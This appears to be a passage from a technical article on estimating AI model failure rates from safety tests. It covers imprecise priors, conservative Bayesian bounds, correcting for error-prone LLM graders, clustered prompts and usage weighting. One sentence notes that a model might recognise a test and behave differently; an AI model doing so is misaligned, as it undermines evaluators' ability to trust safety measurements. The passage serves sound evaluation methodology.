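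The objection is weaker against the ordinary IDM, which lets t take every value up to 1. The upper expectation then falls from 100% to 2.0% after 100 clean runs, and those runs are strong evidence against high failure rates. The objection is stronger against the tester who limited t to 10%, because the same runs gave an upper expectation of only 0.20%, yet a model with a failure rate of 1% would produce 100 clean runs 37% of the time.

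Troffaes and colleagues recommend a range for s as well as for t, and they suggest choosing the range for s by imagining test results. Applied to failure tests, the upper end is the number of clean runs needed to halve your upper expectation of a failure. The lower end is the number of failures in a row needed to halve your lower expectation of a pass. The two numbers differ because a cautious person needs more evidence to become optimistic than to become pessimistic. Their example uses 10 and 1, which raises the upper bound on the expected share of triple failures from 0.08% to 0.33%. For the tester who limits t to 10%, the upper expectation of a failure after 100 clean runs rises from 0.20% to 0.91%.

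### When the test contradicts the prior

A range for s also helps when the results contradict what the tester expected, which statisticians call prior-data conflict. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a failure rate between 2% and 10%, so the tester limits t to that range. To find the bounds when s also has a range, the tester calculates (x + st)/(n + s) for both ends of both ranges and takes the lowest and highest results:

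| Result | s fixed at 10 | s from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 4.7% to 5.5% | 4.7% to 5.5% |
| 20 in 100 | 18.4% to 19.1% | 18.4% to 19.9% |
| 0 in 100 | 0.18% to 0.91% | 0.02% to 0.91% |

With s fixed, the gap between the bounds is 0.73 percentage points in every row, whether the test confirms the tester's expectations or contradicts them. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, criticise the standard model for this. They want the gap to widen when the prior and the data disagree, so that a user who sticks to the prior at least gets a more cautious answer. If s is given a range instead of a single value, the gap roughly doubles when the test finds 20 failures in 100.

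Walter and colleagues also criticize Walley's 1991 model, which gives s a range. The extra width appears as soon as the observed share of failures is outside the expected range, however small the test is. With an expected range of 2% to 10%, a test of ten cases with no failures counts as a conflict, although a model with a failure rate of 5% would produce that result 60% of the time. Setting the lower limit of t to 0 avoids this particular false alarm.

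A deeper difficulty is that s controls both the prior's weight and the width of the range. Raising s to express more confidence in the prior therefore also widens the range, even when the data confirm the prior. Walter and colleagues therefore examine ranges of t that change with s, and a method that combines a model based on prior knowledge with one that assumes almost none. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, continue the search for sets of priors that respond to both conflict and agreement between the prior and the data.

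Widening the range is a poor way for a safety report to show that the results conflict with the tester's expectation, because few readers would notice that 18.4% to 19.9% is wider than usual. If a tester expected a failure rate of at most 10% and observed 20%, the report should state both numbers and discuss why the expectation was wrong.

### Fixing a few beliefs and assuming the worst

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a different way to use partial knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only the few features of the prior that they can defend, then finds the worst answer that any prior with those features could give. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed the approach for systems such as nuclear protection software. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives an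 example of such a feature, 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

Infinitely many priors fit a statement like that. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the worst of them for a claim about the failure rate puts all its probability on just two rates. Let q be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most some goal g, and let c be the higher threshold that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean runs, the lower probability that the rate is at most c is

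q(1 − g)ⁿ / [q(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − c)ⁿ]

The prior must assign probability q to failure rates between 0 and g. Clean runs are more likely at lower rates, so the least favourable place for q is at g. The remaining probability can go anywhere above g. Its least favourable place is just above c, because those rates make a clean test more likely than any others that contradict the claim.

For example, suppose a tester is 90% confident that a model fails on at most 0.1% of cases and wants to claim a rate of at most 1%. After 100 clean runs, the two terms are 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and 0.1 × 0.366 = 0.037. The lower probability is 0.814/0.851, or 95.7%. The result depends strongly on the initial confidence:

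| Starting point | Lower probability that the rate is at most 1%, after 100 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| CBI, 10% confident of at most 0.1% | 21.5% | 569 |
| CBI, 50% confident | 71.2% | 326 |
| CBI, 90% confident | 95.7% | 83 |
| IDM, s = 1 | 63.4% | 299 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if that initial confidence is 10%.

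A single failure can remove the benefit of strong prior confidence. If the 90% prior probability could be placed on a failure rate of exactly zero, one failure would rule out that part of the prior and leave a lower probability of 0. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a floor, the lowest failure rate that is technically possible. With a floor of one in a million, one failure in the 100 runs reduces the lower probability in the example from 95.7% to 0.2%. The same failure reduces the IDM's lower probability with s = 1 from 63% to 26%.

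CBI can require many more failure-free runs than the IDM because it doesn't limit the strength of the prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start with a uniform prior and keep only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of the failure rate: up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and everything above. For a 99% probability that the next 46 cases will also pass, the full uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free runs and CBI requires 46,861. By the IDM's formulas, the same target requires 4,603 runs with s = 1 and about 9,230 with s = 2.

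The worst prior in this example puts 99.99% of its probability on a single failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. At that rate, the chance of 46 clean cases is 98.9%, just short of the target. Because the prior is so concentrated, it takes tens of thousands of clean runs to make this rate implausible. A small s excludes priors like this from the IDM. Such a prior shows which unfavourable conclusions the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out. Salako and Muhammad stress that it doesn't describe what the assessor believes.

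The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior for one question to answer another will give answers that are too optimistic. The IDM is simpler in this respect, because the same two extreme priors give the bounds on the expected failure rate, the upper limit on the failure rate and the chance of a further clean run.

CBI is worth the extra work when the tester can justify q with evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that for self-driving cars this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a coding agent, a comparable source would be an ordinary permission check that blocks file deletion regardless of the language model's output. Confidence of 90% in the language model's own behaviour is much harder to justify because, as Zhao and colleagues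 point out, most established methods of assurance can't be applied to machine learning. A tester who has only 100 clean runs has no basis for choosing q, and the IDM with s = 1 at least doesn't require q.

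## What happens when the grader makes mistakes?

Every bound so far depends on the tester knowing which outputs failed. In practice a grader, often another language model, decides this, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass an output that failed (a miss) or flag a good output as a failure (a false alarm). If the tester builds even a tiny chance of a miss into the IDM, the upper bound on the probability that the next output fails goes back to 100%, and further testing doesn't lower it.

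Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani proved this for the IDM in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (2005). In 2009, they and Marcus Hutter extended the result to every near-ignorance model, meaning any set of priors whose bounds on the probability of the next outcome start at 0 and 1.

### Why the upper bound returns to 100%

Suppose a grader misses each failure with probability 0.1, never raises a false alarm, and flags none of 100 outputs. An output escapes a flag if it is good or if it is a missed failure, which has a combined probability of 1 − 0.9θ. The probability of the whole record is therefore

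(1 − 0.9θ)¹⁰⁰

A model that always fails would produce this record with probability 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero. With a perfect grader, the probability would be (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, which is zero when the failure rate θ is 1.

The difference matters because of the priors at the edge of the IDM's set. As the prior mean t approaches 1, the prior puts almost all its probability on failure rates next to 100%. The record is up to 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable under lower rates, but if t is close enough to 1, the prior probability of those rates is so far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that Bayes' rule leaves the prior almost unchanged. With a perfect grader, one pass rules out θ = 1 and makes the rates next to it very unlikely, so every prior in the set has to change.

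Only priors with t extremely close to 1 cause this problem. With s = 1, the posterior mean in this example exceeds 50% only if t is within about 10⁻⁹⁸ of 1. If t is at most 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰, the posterior mean is at most 1.10%, close to the 0.99% obtained with a perfect grader.

Piatti and colleagues show the same thing with a smaller example from 2005. A grader that errs 20% of the time in each direction records 12 outcomes of one kind and 23 of the other. With s = 2, their plot of the posterior probability of the first kind against t seems to peak at about 34%. The rise to 100% is visible only in a magnified plot of t above 0.99999.

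False alarms have the same effect on the lower bound. Under a prior with t close enough to 0, every flag counts as a false alarm, so the lower bound stays at 0 even if the grader flags 36 outputs in 100.

### The exact conditions

The 2009 theorem covers any quantity that varies continuously with the failure rate, such as the failure rate itself or the chance that the next ten cases all fail. The quantity's upper expectation stays at its maximum after the test if two conditions hold:

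1. The set of priors already gave that maximum as the upper expectation before the test.
2. The observed record has a positive probability at every failure rate where the quantity reaches its maximum, and this probability varies continuously nearby.

The same holds for lower expectations and minimums, so if the record is possible at every failure rate, every bound that was vacuous before the test is still vacuous after it.

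For the IDM's bounds on the next case, Piatti and colleagues also prove the converse. The upper bound on a failure drops below 1 if and only if the tester has at least one record that a failure could never have produced. The lower bound rises above 0 if and only if at least one record could only have come from a failure. The consequences depend on the grader:

| The grader's errors | Lower bound on a failure | Upper bound on a failure |
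|---|---|---|
| None | rises after the first flag | falls after the first pass |
| Misses only | rises after the first flag | stays at 1 |
| False alarms only | stays at 0 | falls after the first pass |
| Both | stays at 0 | stays at 1 |

The theorem assumes the grader's error rates are known, but allowing for uncertainty about them doesn't narrow the bounds. The 2005 paper shows that for two outcomes the bounds stay at 0 and 1 even if the error rate follows a continuous probability distribution and differs from case to case.

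### Does this refute near-ignorance?

Piatti and colleagues think the result is strong evidence against using near-ignorance in real problems, since no real observation is free of error. They also examine three ways around it. One is to predict flags instead of failures. If the grader errs 20% of the time in each direction, the flag rate must lie between 20% and 80%, and the bounds stay at those values whatever the data. Another is to apply the ordinary IDM to the flags and correct for errors afterwards, which can give impossible answers. With the same grader, no flags in ten cases and s = 2, the IDM's upper probability of a flag is 2/12, or 16.7%. That is below the 20% that false alarms alone would produce, so the corrected upper probability of a failure is about −6%.

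The third option is to ignore the errors, as most users of the IDM do. Piatti and colleagues find this hard to justify in theory but acknowledge that it has given useful results in practice, and leave the conflict as an open problem.

Suppose an infallible person checks one more output, in addition to the 100 that the grader passed, and finds it good. With s = 1, the upper bound falls from 100% to 1.09%. A bound that one observation can move so far was not a sensible summary of the other 100. The example also shows that s is the number of observations a prior is worth only when those observations are certainly correct. Fallible observations change the most extreme priors in the set no more than they would change a prior that fixes the failure rate at 100%.

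The theorem shows that a tester who starts from exact near-ignorance cannot learn from fallible records. The tester needs some prior commitment, but it can be very weak. In the example, they only have to rule out being sure to 90 decimal places that the model always fails.

The simplest commitment is to keep t away from 0 and 1, as in the earlier models with a limited prior mean. Piatti and colleagues suggest this but object that the choice of limit is arbitrary. The choice makes little difference for the 100 unflagged outputs, where the upper expectation is 1.09% if t can't exceed 0.99 and 1.10% if the limit is 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰. But it largely determines the answer when the grader is weak and the test is small. For example, if a grader that misses half of all failures passes ten outputs, the upper expectation with s = 1 is 21% if the limit on t is 0.9, 44% if it is 0.99, and 85% if it is 0.999.

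A confidence interval avoids the problem because it uses no prior. The Clopper–Pearson method rejects θ = 1, since a model that always fails would almost never produce 100 unflagged outputs. With no flags in 100 outputs, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is 2.95%. The grader flags 90% of failures, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95%/0.9, or 3.3%. Clopper–Pearson and the IDM with s = 1 therefore stop giving the same upper limit once the grader can err. They agree again, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, if the tester caps t at 1 − 10⁻⁹⁰.

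### How often automated graders err

A miss rate of 10% is realistic, although published error rates vary widely. Some graders are very good. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, gives a language model the correct answer and asks whether a response matches it. On 70,431 responses that a simple rule could also check, the grader was too lenient in 0.50% of cases and too strict in 0.19%. A safety grader in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) agreed closely with a human on which of 185 responses gave content that was both harmful and useful, with a kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

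Other graders are much worse. For *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow their operators' policies, people checked a grader's verdicts on 207 cases. The grader reported violations in 77% of the cases, while the people found them in 20%. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests models that take spoken input, a grader flagged 43 of 314 safe responses. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated answer-checking, cites a language model that accepted a third of the wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems.

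The last column of the table shows how often each grader would flag a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, if its error rates stayed the same:

| Grader's task | False alarms | Misses | Flag rate at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations by agents (*PROBE*) | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| Unsafe responses to speech (*SARSteer*) | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Wrong answers in mathematics (*Checking the Checkers*) | 16% | 34% | 16% |

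Simple rule-based graders can also be unreliable. *StudyBench* (2026) found that a rule-based checker for science and mathematics answers accepted only 30% of the answers that a fuller procedure accepted, mostly because the rules failed to match different ways of writing the same answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest audit of safety graders covered here. It collected 6,642 outputs that one grader had marked as harmful during attacks on four language models. Human labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. This probably overstates how bad they are in general, because the selection left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The audit also can't show how many failures the first grader missed, since nobody labelled the outputs it had passed.

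Errors like these can change which attack looks most dangerous. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt, so the grader has many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms.

Adding more graders has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* found that nine leading models used as graders provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Error rates also depend on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were better at recognising explicit harms, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

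### Why rare failures are the hardest to measure

Let r be the share of failures that the grader catches and f its false-alarm rate. The grader then flags outputs at a rate of

r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

When failures are rare, nearly every output is good, so f applies to nearly the whole test. With a grader that catches 90% of failures, the flag rates are:

| True failure rate | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
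|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.09% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.89% | 5.9% |

When true failures are rare, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1% can produce less than double the flags even if the true failure rate rises a hundredfold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, so the team designs its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. The education company MagicSchool, which runs 21 automated graders, reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) that a false-alarm rate of 1% is enough to swamp the real failures.

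Missed failures distort the estimate less than false alarms do. A grader that misses 10% of failures turns a rate of 0.1% into 0.09%, and one that misses half turns it into 0.05%. But misses make a model look safer than it is, and when the grader flags nothing, the results don't show whether it missed any failures.

### Correcting the count

If the tester knows r and f, solving the flag-rate formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

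θ = (flag rate − f)/(r − f)

To estimate r and f, the tester runs the grader on outputs that people have already labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both the test and these labelled outputs.

Suppose a grader flags 20 of 1,000 outputs. In a labelled set, it flags 2 of 200 good outputs and 45 of 50 failures, so its false alarm rate f is about 1% and its detection rate r is about 90%. The corrected failure rate is (2% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 1.1%, and Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to 2.9%. If the tester counted all 20 flags as failures, the IDM interval with s = 1 would run from 1.2% to 3.1% and wrongly exclude the possibility that nearly all the flags are false alarms.

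About three-quarters of the variance behind the corrected interval comes from measuring f on only 200 good outputs. Running the grader on a million more outputs would barely narrow the interval, so the tester should spend the money on human labels instead.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 graded answers, 200 labelled ones, and a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

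They also ask whether the tester should skip the grader and estimate the rate directly from the human labels. With plenty of labels and equal rates of misses and false alarms, their condition for preferring the grader is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)²

where e is the grader's error rate. For a failure rate of 1%, e must be below 0.96%. In general, the grader improves on the human labels for a rare failure only if it errs less often than the model fails. None of seven graders that Lee and colleagues tried met the condition when judging which of two chatbot answers people preferred, though one did on an easier benchmark.

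Other methods can give narrower intervals. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's average verdict and adds the average difference between the human and grader verdicts on the labelled outputs. In the comparisons of chatbots in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Rogan and Gladen's correction gave intervals too wide to be useful. A refined version of prediction-powered inference came close to the stated 90% coverage, with intervals about 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

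But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the share of failures among the labelled outputs differs from the share in the test. To measure how often the grader misses a rare failure, a tester usually has to collect extra examples of it, which changes the share. Rogan and Gladen's correction still works then, provided that r and f stay the same.

When human labels are scarce, limiting the range of possible error rates for the grader can make the estimated failure rate more accurate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but keep the error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the labelled outputs. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence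 reduced it by up to about 30%. Both gains were largest when there were few labels.

To test a claim that the failure rate is below a threshold, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the threshold into a flag rate. If the grader flags r = 90% of failures and f = 1% of non-failures, a failure rate of 1% corresponds to a flag rate of 1.89%, so the observed flag rate has to be clearly below 1.89% to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. They allow for the uncertainty in r and f, but warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

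Such bounds are easy to calculate when a test has no flags. After 100 unflagged outputs, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the flag rate is 3.6%. If the grader caught 45 of 50 known failures, the lower end of the interval for r is 78%. Dividing 3.6% by 78% gives an upper limit of 4.6% on the failure rate. The 3.6% and 78% limits are each wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the 4.6% limit is wrong at most 5% of the time. The tester doesn't need to know f, because false alarms only make a test without flags less likely.

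### When the grader's error rates are uncertain

All these corrections assume that the grader errs as often on the test as it did on the labelled outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this may not hold, because a grader's error rates can depend on the sequence of actions it reads and so differ between agents. A newer model may also make subtler mistakes than the 50 failures used to measure r. When the labelled outputs don't cover the agent under test, the paper recommends reporting a set of possible values instead of a single corrected rate.

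A tester can do this by using ranges for r and f, much as the IDM uses a range for t. Suppose the flag rate is 2%, the grader catches between 80% and 95% of failures, and its false-alarm rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%. The corrected failure rate then lies between 0.5% and 1.9%, before allowing for the size of the test. If the false-alarm rate could be as high as 2%, the lower end would be zero.

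## What if the test cases do not represent real use?

Even with a perfect grader, every interval so far assumes that the n test cases are independent draws from the source the reader cares about. The IDM varies the prior but combines every prior with the same binomial model. If many cases are near-copies of one another, or if real users ask for different things, all the posteriors are wrong in the same way, and the gap between the bounds doesn't widen to reflect this.

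### When 9,000 runs come from 90 prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get an unsafe one later. Broadwater (2026) measured this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Four language models each answered every prompt 100 times at the least random setting, for 9,000 runs per model. Harmful answers, unclear refusals and gibberish all counted as failures. GPT-OSS 20B failed in 7.8% of its runs and Gemma 3N E4B in 19.5%.

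Broadwater contrasts these rates with a benchmark-style test that ran each prompt three times, in which the same two models scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides failures. More runs do reveal more prompts that fail occasionally, but they can't explain such a large difference in the averages, because the expected share of failures is the same in three runs as in a hundred. Something else, perhaps the grading, must also have differed.

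If a fifth model passed all 9,000 runs and the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.033%. If instead each prompt either always fails or never fails, the test effectively has only 90 cases, and the limit is 3.3%, about a hundred times higher.

The lower limit applies only to how often the model fails on these 90 prompts if users send all of them equally often. It holds even if the prompts differ in difficulty, because for a given average failure rate, a test with no failures is most likely when every prompt has the same rate. The higher limit applies to the wider source from which the tester drew the prompts. It holds however similar the repeated runs of each prompt are, because the first runs alone provide 90 independent cases.

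To see what happens between the two extremes, we can give each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and strength ν. This is the same distribution as a prior with θ in place of t and ν in place of s, but here it describes how prompts differ and not what the tester believes. The chance that one prompt passes 100 runs is

(1 − θ) · (1 − νθ/(ν + 1)) · (1 − νθ/(ν + 2)) · … · (1 − νθ/(ν + 99))

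The factors get closer to 1 because each pass is evidence that this particular prompt is a safe one, so later runs tell us less. Raising the product to the power of 90 gives the chance of a clean test, and the upper limit is the θ at which that chance is 5%. For rare failures, a prompt that has failed once fails on its next run with a probability of about 1/(ν + 1), which makes ν easier to interpret:

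| ν | Chance that a prompt that failed once fails again | 95% upper limit after 9,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| no clustering | same as for any other prompt | 0.033% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.048% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.64% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 2.2% |
| always or never | 100% | 3.3% |

A test with no failures gives very little evidence about which row applies, because only failures can show whether failures cluster. The tester has to rely on other evidence, some of which points toward the bottom of the table. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 programming tasks with one attempt and 49.4% with three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 85%. The two extra attempts solved only about six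 of the 136 tasks that had failed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* project found a similar split on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where models solved some tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that allowed for extra variation between tasks fitted the results better than a plain binomial one. Safety refusals may be less consistent, since Broadwater found prompts that failed in some of the 100 runs but in none of the three.

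Increasing s is no substitute for modelling the clusters. With n = 9,000, the tester would have to raise s to about 275 to get an upper limit of 3.3%, and that value of s would have nothing to do with prior beliefs. The simplest cautious approach is to set n to the number of distinct prompts. A tester learns much more about the source from 9,000 runs on different prompts than from 9,000 runs on 90 repeated prompts, although writing and checking the extra prompts takes more work.

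### Estimating a rate from clustered cases

When a test finds failures, the results show how much they cluster by prompt. GPT-OSS's 7.8% failure rate would have a 95% interval of 7.3% to 8.4% if all 9,000 runs were independent. If each prompt either failed every time or never failed, the result would be equivalent to 7 failures in 90 prompts, with an interval of 3.2% to 15.4%.

One standard remedy is to correct the standard error, the part of the quick formula under the square root. Bowyer and colleagues give the clustered version that Evan Miller recommended for language model tests in 2024:

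clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i fails and 0 if it passes, ȳ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases in the same cluster. If cases in a cluster tend to fail together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. When comparing temperature settings, Broadwater instead uses a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with all their runs.

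Neither remedy helps after a clean test, because both then give an interval from 0% to 0%, as the quick formula does.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated clusters, drawing each cluster's rate from a beta distribution as above. Ordinary intervals that ignored the clusters did badly on small tests, and so did the clustered standard error. Only a Bayesian model that estimated θ and ν together had the right coverage at every test size. As in their main simulation, the test favored the Bayesian model because the data came from its own priors. The model gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.8% for 9,000 clean runs of 90 prompts, but this figure depends heavily on the prior for ν.

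Such a model also improves the estimates for individual clusters. Suppose a tester wants a failure rate for each risk category, and category j has xⱼ failures in nⱼ cases. Estimating each category from its own cases alone is unreliable when there are few of them, while using the overall rate for every category hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. For given values of θ and ν, the estimate for category j is

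(xⱼ + νθ)/(nⱼ + ν)

With an overall failure rate of 5% and ν = 10, a category with no failures in five cases gets an estimate of 3.3%, and one with no failures in 100 gets 0.45%. The formula is the posterior mean from a single beta prior, but the tester estimates the prior's mean and strength from the other categories rather than having to choose them.

The AI Security Institute built HiBayES around this idea, partly because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. HiBayES can model data with several levels, such as repeated attempts within tasks, tasks within subjects, and subjects within a whole evaluation. It accounts for clustering, but it computes one posterior from one set of prior assumptions, so it leaves out the doubt about the prior that the IDM was designed to express.

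### When real use has a different mix of tasks

A test can consist of perfectly independent cases and still describe the wrong source. Software engineers use the term operational profile for the distribution of tasks that a system meets in actual use. If a share w₁ of real tasks is of one kind, w₂ of another, and so on, the failure rate in use is

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + …

The mix of tasks in the test may be quite different from the mix in real use. Suppose a model passes all of 90 chat questions and 10 coding tasks, which gives a pooled 95% upper limit of 2.95% on the failure rate. If half of the tasks in real use are coding tasks, that limit is far too low. Ten coding tasks without a failure are compatible with a coding failure rate of up to 25.9%, so the limit on the overall rate is about 12.9%. The IDM's upper expectation with s = 1 also rises, from 1.0% for the pooled test to 5.1% when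 the tester applies the IDM to each kind of task separately and weights the results equally.

Results from two reading benchmarks show how much the weights can matter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 90.9% of questions right on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, which uses school reading exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. Weighting these scores in three ways gives the following failure rates:

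| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% (the share in the test) | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

A bigger test with the same mix of tasks would narrow the interval around 27.6%, but GPT-4o's users might see failures less than half as often, or 1.5 times as often, if their mix is different. The mix hardly matters for Claude. Reporting results for each kind of task lets readers weight them to match their own use, which they can't do with a single overall rate.

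Reweighting works only for kinds of task that the test contains. If a share u of real tasks is of a kind the tester never tried, the failure rate on that share could be anything from 0 to 100%. After 100 cases without a failure, if u = 5%, the upper limit on the overall rate rises from 2.95% to 0.95 × 2.95% + 5%, or 7.8%. More tests of the kinds already tried cannot bring this limit below 5%.

Unlike most software, a language model might recognise a test and behave differently when it does. Its failure rate in the test may then differ from its rate in use, even when the tasks are the same.

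Testers can reduce the mismatch by drawing cases from real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed its own staff's coding tasks. But logs come from past use, and people often start using a new model for things its predecessor couldn't do.

### HIP-LLM: sets of priors with usage weights

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine partial pooling, usage weights and a set of priors in one method, HIP-LLM (for "hierarchical imprecise probability"), published in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* in 2026. HIP-LLM is related to the IDM but is much more elaborate.

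The method works with success rates instead of failure rates and has three levels. At the bottom are narrow kinds of task, such as basic Python problems. These belong to broader domains, such as coding, and the domains together make up the whole model's workload. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Within a domain, each kind of task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. All kinds of task in the domain share μ and ν, so results on one affect the estimates for the others.
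2. μ has a beta prior with parameters a and b, and ν has a gamma prior (a distribution over positive numbers) with parameters c and d.
3. Instead of fixing these four numbers, the assessor gives a range for each. In the main experiments, a and b run from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25.
4. For each combination, the program updates the prior with the test results and averages the success rates using the operational profile, first within domains and then across them.
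5. The highest and lowest curves over all combinations form an envelope around the possible posterior distributions.

HIP-LLM also estimates the probability that the next m tasks all succeed. If the overall success rate is p, this probability is pᵐ, which the program averages over each posterior. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period. For a language model, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues replace the period with a number of tasks.

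With the ranges in step 3, the expected success rate before any data, a/(a + b), can be anything from 7.7% to 92.3%, whereas the IDM allows 0 to 100%. So HIP-LLM does not start from near-ignorance, even with ranges this wide, and it is meant for assessors who can narrow them further. In one example, an assessor expects a success rate of 80% to 90% on reasoning tasks and gives that prior the weight of 30 to 100 observations, compared with the one or two normally used in the IDM.

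Such beliefs are hard to translate into ranges. For that example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest letting a range from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But these ranges allow a = 8 with b = 4, which gives an expected success rate of 67%, well below what the assessor believes.

Unlike the IDM, HIP-LLM has no short formula for its bounds, so the program samples 160 combinations of the four parameters for each domain and keeps the lowest and highest results. The exact bounds could be slightly wider than the ones it finds.

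### How HIP-LLM performed

The experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each model answered two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading questions, with a fresh session for every task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage data, so they made the weights proportional to the size of each benchmark, which gave reading 85% of the total. They acknowledge that these weights do not replace a real operational profile, and suggest usage logs and OpenAI's published data on how people use ChatGPT as better sources.

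For a single task, they report expected success rates of about 80% to 87% for all four models. At those rates, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 11% to 25%. The accuracies they list for GPT-4o, combined with their weights, give a success rate of 68% and make it the least reliable of the four, but the graphs put it second. This inconsistency makes the rankings less informative than the method.

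A simulation gives a clearer test, because the true success rate is known to be 58.6%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated four kinds of task with 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 cases. They then estimated the overall rate with three sets of weights: the shares in the test, the true usage shares with errors of up to 20%, and the true shares themselves. The table compares HIP-LLM with an ordinary Bayesian estimate that uses a uniform prior for each kind of task:

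| Weights | Uniform prior, 90% interval | HIP-LLM, range of medians | HIP-LLM, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the test | 55.5% to 59.2% | 57.1% to 57.5% | 55.3% to 59.4% |
| Approximate usage shares | 54.6% to 60.1% | 57.0% to 57.7% | 54.2% to 60.5% |
| True usage shares | 54.9% to 60.6% | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

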